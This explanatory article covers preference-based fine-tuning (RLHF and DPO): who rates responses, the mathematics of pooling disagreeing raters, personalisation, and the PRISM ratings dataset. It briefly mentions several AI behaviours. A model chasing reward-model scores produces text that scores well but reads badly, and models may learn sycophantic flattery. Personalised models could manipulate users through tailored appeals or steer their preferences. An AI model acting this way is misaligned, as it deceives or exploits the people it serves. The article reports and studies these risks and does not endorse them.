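# Do a few people's ratings make a language model that suits everyone? Preference-based fine-tuning, diverse users and individual adaptation

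## How preference-based fine-tuning works and whose ratings it uses

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The trained model can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, which had only this training, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it returned three more requests for stories.

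Preference-based fine-tuning turns such a model into one that people want to use. People compare responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The people who compare the model's answers are called raters, annotators or labellers. In the best-documented case there were about forty of them. There are far more target users, meaning the people who will use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 billion consumer users of AI within three years. Developers usually use pooled training, in which they train one model on all the ratings together and keep no record of who gave which. Testing is needed to find out whether the resulting model suits people who gave no ratings.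 The main alternative is individual adaptation, which makes the model's behaviour depend on the user it is talking to.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response.

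From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the result.

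Suppose someone asks how to tell a manager that they are leaving. Response A is brief and direct, response B is longer and warmer, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. The training loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. If we treat the two scores as free numbers, training moves each one in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. With a step of size one, a choice of A moves the scores to 1.51 and 0.09 and raises the predicted chance of A to 81%. A choice of B moves them further, to 0.51 and 1.09, and lowers the chance of A to 36%.

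If 69 of 100 raters choose A, the scores stay 0.8 apart, because 69 small adjustments in A's favor cancel 31 large ones in the other direction. The formula has no term for the rater's identity, so the scores come out the same whether 31 people always choose the warmer answer or all 100 waver, each choosing it 31% of the time.

In the last step the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here and no further human judgement. The quantity to maximise, leaving out a term that preserves the model's skill on ordinary text, is

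r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in answer to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this step began. The second part is a leash. The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model that chases its scores too hard ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a response that has become twenty times as likely as before pays a penalty of 0.06 points.

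Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The model that maximises the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

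Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so that last term cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train it directly on the pairs. With β at 0.5, a 69% preference for A corresponds to an approximately fivefold shift in the model's odds between A and B, in A's favour. DPO changes the training method but uses the same human input, which is why Coyne (2026) applies almost all of his analysis of raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* to both methods.

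### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired its raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers also graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, looking for a score of 6 out of 7. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those who passed received written instructions, which changed during the project, and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

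Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. The survey is weak evidence about working conditions even on this one project, because fewer than half of the team replied and the company that had hired them ran it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, presents testimony from US data workers and refers in its subtitle to "Big Tech's Exploitation".

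Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure captures the preferences of the contractors, the customers who supplied the prompts, and the researchers themselves, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, settled the edge cases, and used their own judgements as the standard in the screening test. They told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rating from this project therefore reflects both the contractor's taste and the company's policy at the time, and the data do not separate the two.

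Buying ratings has since become an industry. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current to 2026, describes a typical small contract as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and detailed instructions that buyer and vendor agree on in advance. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Professional workers now produce the data for the most popular models, and Lambert considers it an open question how their workplace affects their choices.

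### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind current models than about those forty people. The index by Wan and colleagues scores companies on 100 items of public information. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also rewrote many items and added new companies. Three of the items cover where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and how the workers are paid, where they live and what protects them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already reported that data labour was opaque at most or all developers.

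Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scored zero on all three. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company confirmed that it uses internal teams and several outside vendors but called the rest proprietary. The assessors credited it with substantial detail on wellbeing standards for crowd workers. They gave no credit for the rating instructions Anthropic published with earlier research, because they could not tell whether the company still used them.

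Company disclosures changed little in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has one paragraph on crowd workers, which lists "preference selection" among their tasks and commits the company to fair pay in almost the same words as the 2025 card for Claude 4. It doesn't give the number of workers, their countries, their wages or their instructions. The European Union's AI Act has also led companies to publish summaries of training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data and adds that chats may be used in training when users send feedback or opt in, as may data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and data from vendors and "experienced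 professionals". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 refers to material that users, human trainers and researchers provide. None of these documents describes the people who judged the responses.

Some of what the public knows came out by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* covers a leaked document that named a vendor, Surge AI, and listed the sites its workers could and could not use while writing prompts and answers for Claude. Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human ratings and ratings by other AI models. Some teams use a ready-made reward model instead of human raters, and so adopt the preferences of somebody else's raters.

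Outsiders cannot measure how much a commercial model's raters differ from the public, so researchers who study the question have to rely on public collections of ratings and on models they train themselves.

### How rating differs from use

The most obvious gap is between the people who rate the answers and the people who use the models or are affected by them. Ouyang and colleagues called their contractors "clearly not representative" of the second group. A larger and more varied pool of raters would narrow this gap but might not change the others.

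Topics and languages differ as well. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's service. The company had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. Chat accounted for 8.4% of the prompts, though the public soon came to use such models through chat. At least 96% of the data was in English. Raters sometimes ran a simple instruction in another language through a translation service and judged the result. The finished model often answered in English to requests in other languages.

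Raters work from instructions and read a stranger's request without seeing where it came from or what will happen next. For borderline cases, OpenAI's guidance was to imagine receiving the response from a customer assistant. Raters still had to guess what someone else needed, and the researchers accepted that they could misread what the user meant. The researchers dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about later use. Letting users rate their own conversations would remove the guesswork, but Lambert reports a worry among researchers that people who judge answers to their own prompts will reward sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy.

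The last gap is time, because raters judge an earlier model than the one the public uses. Most InstructGPT comparisons involved responses from the version trained on written examples, before any reinforcement learning. Developers try to collect ratings on the current family of models because each has its own writing style, but Lambert notes that vendors schedule specialist work weeks ahead, and that data becomes outdated if a team cannot use it promptly. What users want can also change after release, and ratings collected beforehand cannot reflect that.

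These gaps matter for reading test results, because a test usually closes some of them and leaves others open. In prediction for known raters, the training data includes some of a person's ratings, and the test uses further comparisons by the same person. In prediction for unseen users, the training data includes nothing from the person. If forty raters each make 100 comparisons, withholding ten of each rater's comparisons from training tests prediction for known raters. Withholding all the comparisons of eight raters, who are then called held-out raters, tests prediction for unseen users. Even those eight were recruited in the same way and given the same instructions as the other thirty-two. A stricter test would recruit people from among the target users. An even stricter test would measure whether they are content with what the tuned model writes for them, which is more than predicting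 their choice between two given texts.

InstructGPT's headline result shows why the distinction matters. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The prompts were new, but the judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data. (The team also ran a small test with held-out raters.)

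Disagreement among raters limits how high any of these scores can go. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two raters drawn at random from a pool agree that often, simple probability implies that one fixed answer per comparison can match at most about 84% of individual choices. A model needs information about the individual user to do better.

### Three things a rater could be doing

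Whether a mismatch between raters and users is a failure depends on what the ratings were for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature whose verdict binds the designers because of who the raters are. He argues that each role calls for a different way of running the rating work.

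| Role | Whom to choose | Typical question | Sound check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels | One winner per comparison |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | One winner per comparison |
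| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is a poor guide, since people differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative draw | Should the system be able to produce this? | Agreement is a poor guide here too | Majority rule as a starting point, with an argument for its fairness |

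Coyne assigns InstructGPT to the extension role because of the researchers' own statement and because they tended to select people who agreed with them. He also finds it inconsistent, since asking candidates which groups they could speak for belongs to the evidence role, and telling raters to check that a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. One rater may follow the company, another their conscience, and a third their guess at public opinion, and the reward model then averages answers to three different questions. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement in such data, though Coyne does not measure how much.

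Authority is the most contestable of the three. Raters work for the designers, so it is odd to say they have authority over them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then submit to them, and a company could do the same. This shows that rater authority is possible, but the company would still have to choose raters through a random or representative draw and agree to be bound by them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions such an arrangement in its 2026 disclosures.

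The meaning of "transfer" depends on the raters' role. Under extension, ratings transfer when they lead the model to do what the designers would have wanted in a new case. If a user dislikes the result on a question of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, the user disagrees with the company, and the ratings may have worked perfectly. But if the designers want to please users, the raters' task is to track users' wishes, and users' reactions show whether the ratings transfer.

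When ratings are evidence about facts, such as whether a medicine dose is right, transfer means that the answer is also correct for people who gave no ratings. This should be checked with an expert or against a record, not by whether those people approve of the answer. When ratings are evidence about preferences, transfer has its usual statistical meaning, that judgements from a sample predict those of the population. This should be tested on unseen users drawn from that population. Most research on unseen users assumes this second meaning.

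If ratings apply to other people because the raters have authority to decide for them, the ratings don't need to predict what those people would choose. A law can bind a citizen who would have voted against it. In the same way, on a politically contested question, the ratings apply to someone who gave none if the raters were drawn fairly and minorities had a proper hearing, even when a reward model would have wrongly predicted that person's choice.

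## What theory says about learning from a limited group of raters

Mathematics can partly answer whether a few people's preferences predict those of many. Some theorems cover how many raters a developer needs when the raters come from the target users. Others describe what a model learns from pooled ratings when people disagree, and these hold however many ratings the developer collects.

### Many raters or many ratings

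Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a limit on how badly a set of ratings can misrepresent a population. Suppose a developer recruits m raters at random from the target users, and each judges n comparisons. Take any model that predicts choices, and let L_train be its average loss on those mn comparisons, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let L_all be the average loss the same model would have on new comparisons judged by people from the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

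|L_all − L_train| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W, the within-person variance, measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. B, the between-person variance, measures how much the average loss differs from one person to another, so it is large when the model predicts some people well and others badly. δ is the chance of drawing a sample for which the limit doesn't hold. Setting it to 0.05 gives 95% confidence and makes g equal to ln 40, about 3.69.

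The proof treats each rater as a single draw from the population. One rater's average loss over n comparisons has a variance of W/n + B. Asking that person more questions shrinks W/n but doesn't change B, because the answers still describe only one person. If n grows while the number of raters, m, stays fixed, the limit therefore stays above zero. As m grows, the limit falls to zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

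In a hypothetical example, W is 0.04, B is 0.01, and the developer pays for 10,000 comparisons in total.

| Raters (m) | Comparisons each (n) | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same ten raters would change the 0.273 only in the fourth decimal place. With forty raters, roughly the size of the InstructGPT team, the figure could not fall below 0.084 with these variances. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is best spent on one comparison per rater, though they accept that this is often impractical. A developer who screens and instructs every rater, as OpenAI did, has good reason to keep each one for longer.

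These figures are upper limits, and for small groups they are loose. With ten raters the formula would give 0.25 even if both variances were zero, while the typical gap in this example (its standard deviation) is only about 0.03. The formula also applies only to a model chosen before anyone looked at the ratings. For a model trained on those ratings, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result that compares the trained model with the best one available. In that result, g also depends on how many meaningfully different models the training could have produced. A million candidates would raise g from 3.7 to 17.5, and training a large neural network could produce vastly more than a million. The theory is therefore useful for understanding how error changes with m and n, but it is a poor way to certify any particular product.

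### When the raters are unlike the users

All of this assumes that the raters are a random sample of the target users. Suppose there are two types of people, and type A prefer a certain response 80% of the time while type B prefer it 20% of the time. In a rater pool that is 80% type A, the response wins 68% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If only 40% of the target users are type A, they would choose it 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). Training on this pool's ratings would produce a model that favours a response most users would reject.

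Adding raters from the same pool makes the estimate of that pool's preferences more precise, but it does not correct for differences between the pool and the model's users. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share p, based on one vote from each of m randomly drawn people, as p(1 − p)/m. With 1,000 raters and p at 68%, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points.

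The size of the error is the difference between the two types' preferences multiplied by the difference between a type's share of the raters and its share of the users, here 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points. The error is zero if the raters are representative or if both types answer alike, as they do on whether a reply is in the language the user asked for.

If the developer has recorded each rater's type, reweighting can correct the estimate. Counting each type B vote three times and each type A vote as half a vote gives 44%. The weighted estimate is less precise, with 1,000 raters giving about the same precision as 500 drawn directly from the users. Reweighting fails if the pool has no type B raters, or if its type B raters differ from the type B users in some way the developer did not record.

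Raters can also differ from users because of the conditions they work in. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds a variable s, the rater's state while judging, to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the reward becomes r(x, y | s). Training data then reflect an average over the states raters were in. If states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as extra noise, and collecting more data helps. If most raters judge late in a long shift and have come to favour whichever answer is quicker to read, every batch contains that bias, and collecting more data does not remove it. The model does not determine how large such biases are in commercial rating work, which has to be measured.

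### What pooled training computes when people differ

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters leaves a problem, because raters who disagree produce conflicting training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming a fixed set of responses, unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. They prove that the model's scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average rate at which each response beats the others.

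This happens because, once training has finished, the win rates that the model predicts for each response against all the others must have the same total as that response's win rates in the data (setting aside a small term that keeps scores from growing without limit). A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the response with more wins in the data must have the higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the same of DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, so removing the reward model does not change the voting rule.

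Borda count can give a different result from both majority rule and maximising average benefit, as it does in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, restated here for ten people who always choose what they value more.

| Response | Value to the ten people | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to six people, 0 to four | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 to nine people, 1 to one | 2.8 | 65% |
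| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Six of the ten prefer X to Y, and six prefer X to Z. X also has by far the highest average value. But fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives Y the highest score, 1.17, compared with 1.03 for X and 0 for Z, because Y beats Z nine times in ten. The fitted model predicts that X will beat Y 46% of the time, although the true figure is 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known defects of Borda count that preference-based fine-tuning inherits, including this failure to pick an option that wins every head-to-head vote and the erasure of rare but important preferences.

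With two responses, Borda count and majority rule agree, and neither accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response X and nothing from Y, while 40% gain 5 from Y and nothing from X. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, though its average gain is 0.6 and Y's is 2.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though poorer students depend on that information and the majority gains only a little convenience.

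The last step of training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. If raters prefer X to Y by 60:40, the two scores differ by 0.41. That gap multiplies the model's odds of giving X over Y by more than 600 million at the optimum of the expression in the previous section, with β at the 0.02 used for InstructGPT. With β at 1, it would multiply them by 1.5, and a model that began equally likely to give either answer would give X 60% of the time. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects to the version with no penalty because a model that always gives the Borda winner cannot reflect a divided population.

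The outcome also depends on which responses the developer compares and how often. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Users of one type value the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and users of the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third makes up 2% of the responses in the comparisons, DPO ranks the second response top, but at 4% it ranks the first response top. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not remove the effect. The researchers also estimated how much each political group valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of answers under comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. These estimates reflect real people's preferences, but for survey answers rather than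 chatbot responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by their average value when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as they might if raters were merely careless. The guarantee no longer holds when some responses divide people more than others do. Average value may also be the wrong target, because it lets a small group with extreme feelings outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. Shirali and colleagues adopt average value as the natural choice for a single shared model but call the decision a social and policy question.

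Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data, such as differences between raters or the instructions they were given. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of ratings. The difference would probably have been smaller if the researchers had not used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data so that prompts would not reveal the instruction. To reduce the problem, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the bottom of the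 range cut the 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

Pooling also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters always gain influence over the model by reporting stronger preferences than they have, and that there is no optimal degree of exaggeration. Someone who mildly prefers formal answers does better by choosing the formal answer every time. This matters little for contractors, who may never use the product, but more for users whose feedback is used in training.

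### Why anonymous ratings cannot reveal the average

No algorithm can learn how strongly people feel from their votes alone, because votes don't record it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, X and Y, and two imaginary populations in which everyone values X at 0. In the first population, half the people value Y at 3 and half at −1, so Y's average is 1 and Y is better. In the second, half value Y at 1 and half at −3, so Y's average is −1 and X is better. Both populations vote 50:50, so any algorithm that uses only the votes must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for one of them.

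This proof assumes that each person always picks the response they prefer, so recording who cast each vote would not help, because the votes don't show how strong anyone's preference is. If people choose less consistently when two responses are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, then the consistency of a person's choices does indicate the strength of their preference. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average still cannot be learned from anonymous votes, for any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with its value.

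One of their examples shows why it then matters who cast each vote. Nine people in ten slightly prefer response Y to X, by half a point, and one in ten finds Y offensive and rates it 10.5 points lower than X. X is better on average, but by the Bradley-Terry formula Y wins 56% of votes. Y also wins 56% of votes in a population where everyone prefers it by 0.24 points, and there it is the better response. Anonymous data are the same in both cases. A developer who asks each person twice and links the answers can tell the populations apart, because 35% of people pick Y both times in the divided population and 31% do in the uniform one.

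The smallest remedy Shirali and colleagues propose is to link pairs of ratings by the same person, without recording anything else about that person. They use the links to estimate how much people disagree about each comparison and correct DPO accordingly, but the result is still an approximation. An exact answer requires a person of every type to judge every comparison, and DPO to learn only from the unanimous ones. This works because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that everyone picks Y rather than everyone picking X depend only on the sum of their preferences. They also prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the language model directly, without a reward model, has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three artificial types who liked long, short or medium-length text, the unanimity method raised DPO's agreement with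 the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them would avoid discarding these comparisons but takes more computation and storage.

### Choosing after the user is known

All these remedies aim at one model for everybody. Barreto and colleagues make the formal case for individual adaptation with a simple game. A player must choose which of two responses to show, and scores a point if the user prefers it. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first response. If the player chooses before learning who the user is, the best possible score is

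max(E[z(h)], 1 − E[z(h)])

where E is the average over users. If the player chooses afterwards, the best possible score is

E[max(z(h), 1 − z(h))]

A player who knows who the user is can never do worse than one who doesn't, because they can ignore the information. The informed player does better whenever some users lean one way and some the other. If 51% of users always want one response and 49% always want the other, giving everyone the same response satisfies at most 51% of them, while choosing for each user satisfies everyone. If all users prefer the same response and differ only in how strongly, knowing who they are doesn't help.

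In the earlier example with two types of user, a model trained on the unrepresentative pool shows a response that users prefer 44% of the time. A model trained on a representative sample shows the other response, which users prefer 56% of the time. A model that knows each user's type satisfies them 80% of the time. A perfect sample of raters therefore adds 12 percentage points, and knowing each user's type adds another 24.

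That last figure assumes the model identifies every user's type correctly, which takes evidence from the user. Suppose the model instead guesses the type from one earlier comparison on which the types also split 80:20. It guesses correctly 80% of the time, and the user prefers its response 68% of the time. With three earlier comparisons, the user prefers its response 74% of the time. The representative fixed choice satisfied type B users, who make up 60% of users, 80% of the time and type A users only 20% of the time. After one comparison, both groups are satisfied 68% of the time, so adapting on this little evidence raises the average but leaves the majority worse off.

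### What adaptation costs in data

Real users do not fall into two known types, so a model needs more information from each of them. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse a common design in which the model describes each response by k features that are the same for everyone, and a user embedding records how much weight one person gives to each feature. Everybody's ratings help the model learn the features, but it can learn a person's weights only from that person's own ratings.

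If the underlying text representation has 1,000 dimensions and ten features are enough, separate models for 1,000 people need a million parameters, while the shared design needs about 20,000. But the model's accuracy for each person still depends on how many ratings that person gives. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error for an individual shrinks no faster than √(k/n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons that person has made. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons from the same person, and other people's ratings cannot replace them. The guarantee for a newcomer also depends on varied raters, because it assumes that the original raters' weights differ along all k features. If all the raters liked politeness equally, the model would have little data from which to learn that some users dislike it.

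A less demanding option is to sort people into K groups and train one model for each group. Park and colleagues show that more groups reduce bias, the error from treating unlike people alike, but increase variance, the error from training each model on less data. One group is pooled training, and one group per person is individual adaptation. The best number lies between these extremes and depends on how much people differ and how many ratings each person gives.

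Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If users agree, a model that can tell them apart needs more data to do as well as a simpler model that cannot. Their own design uses shared features with personal weights, and they tested it mainly on artificial users. The design is also hard to reconcile with their advice about budgets. One comparison from each of many raters is the best way to measure a population, but it gives a developer almost no information about how any one rater's judgements relate to one another.

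### The 2026 argument against aggregation

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper from the University of Chicago, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. She calls the result "preference mediocrity". If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the second group gets a model that suits them badly, and someone in the minority on tone, length and formality gets one that suits them badly on all three. She also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but acknowledges that its formal conditions do not carry over directly to preference-based fine-tuning. Borda count and the non-learnability proof support her argument more directly.

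She describes personalisation as helping people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. That follows from the choice game if the model has accurate information about its users' preferences. With one or three earlier comparisons per person, as in the example above, the majority is worse off, so the claim depends on how much information the model has about someone before it starts to adapt.

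Gârbacea takes up six objections. To the argument that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people, she replies that averages hide people who are badly served and that users cannot miss something they have never tried. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the gains from individual adaptation would be large, which depends on how often users want opposite things. She answers worries about cost with systems that serve thousands of small per-user adjustments from a single graphics processor. This addresses the cost of computing, but not the limit Park and colleagues prove, which is on ratings from each person. To the objection that preferences are unstable, she replies that they need better modelling. The same limit weakens this reply, because when preferences change with mood or expertise, a person's few older ratings become less useful. To people who would put raw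 capability first, she replies that a model which misjudges its user's expertise has failed that user whatever its test scores.

The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. A model with a detailed profile of someone can use the arguments and emotional appeals that work on them. Gârbacea responds that forcing everyone into a system built for the majority is also manipulation, through homogenisation. A uniform model can shift opinion, and she cites a study that found a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. But the study does not isolate pooled training as the cause, and a uniform model has no record of one person's weak points. She is more cautious when discussing risks, and accepts that personalised systems could gradually steer people's preferences towards commercial or political ends, and could lock them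 into their present values by making those too comfortable.

She answers the remaining objection, that society needs shared standards to hold AI systems accountable, with "bounded personalization". Models would freely adapt their style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, but would adapt on value-laden or emotionally charged subjects only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties would be the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single model may be preferable where a common notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

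These boundaries limit how much of the aggregation problem adaptation can solve. Raters disagree about which requests are too dangerous to answer, but the developer still needs one policy on this for all users. If that policy comes from pooled ratings, the points above about unrepresentative pools and Borda count still apply. Gârbacea proposes setting the boundaries through transparent deliberation that people can contest, which is closer to giving raters authority than to measuring their preferences.

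## What large collections of ratings show about how people differ

Whether one model can suit everyone depends partly on things like how often people want opposite things and whether their differences follow age, country or politics. Answering these questions takes data. Ordinary training sets rarely record who gave which rating, but several research groups have built collections that do.

### PRISM

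For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations with language models in late 2023. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to touch on the person's values, and two had to touch on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn. The study produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

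Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these raters wrote their own prompts and received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their scores reflect their own preferences more than an interpretation of company policy. The slider also records how strongly someone feels, which a vote does not, although Kirk and colleagues accept that it adds noise and that scores are hard to compare between people. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. As a result, PRISM contains little information about whether people like long or heavily formatted answers.

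PRISM's UK and US samples, about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran 33 smaller national studies to cover the rest of the world. The whole sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people. PRISM has no data on people who speak no English or would never do paid online tasks, though a chatbot's target users include many of them.

People's identities were somewhat related to what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age and religion predicted who raised each one. Of these associations, 11% passed a threshold that chance alone would pass about 1% of the time. Older people raised elections and travel more than younger people did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But people with varied backgrounds raised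 most topics. Of the small groups of similar prompts that the researchers examined, 84% came from people at least as varied as a random draw would produce.

The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, Meta's Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants differed a good deal in which of the top ten models they ranked best.

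*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a later study from Prolific itself, covers far more people and finer groups, but only two countries. It had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of models, drawn from a set of 28, and pick a winner. Within age groups, a model's rank differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

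Kirk and colleagues also simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants, let each group pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how well that model suited the whole national sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better but suited people who were not White less well. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, against 25% if all four were equally popular. The groups chose between finished models, and the study did not train a new model on each group's ratings.

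### When every candidate response is alike

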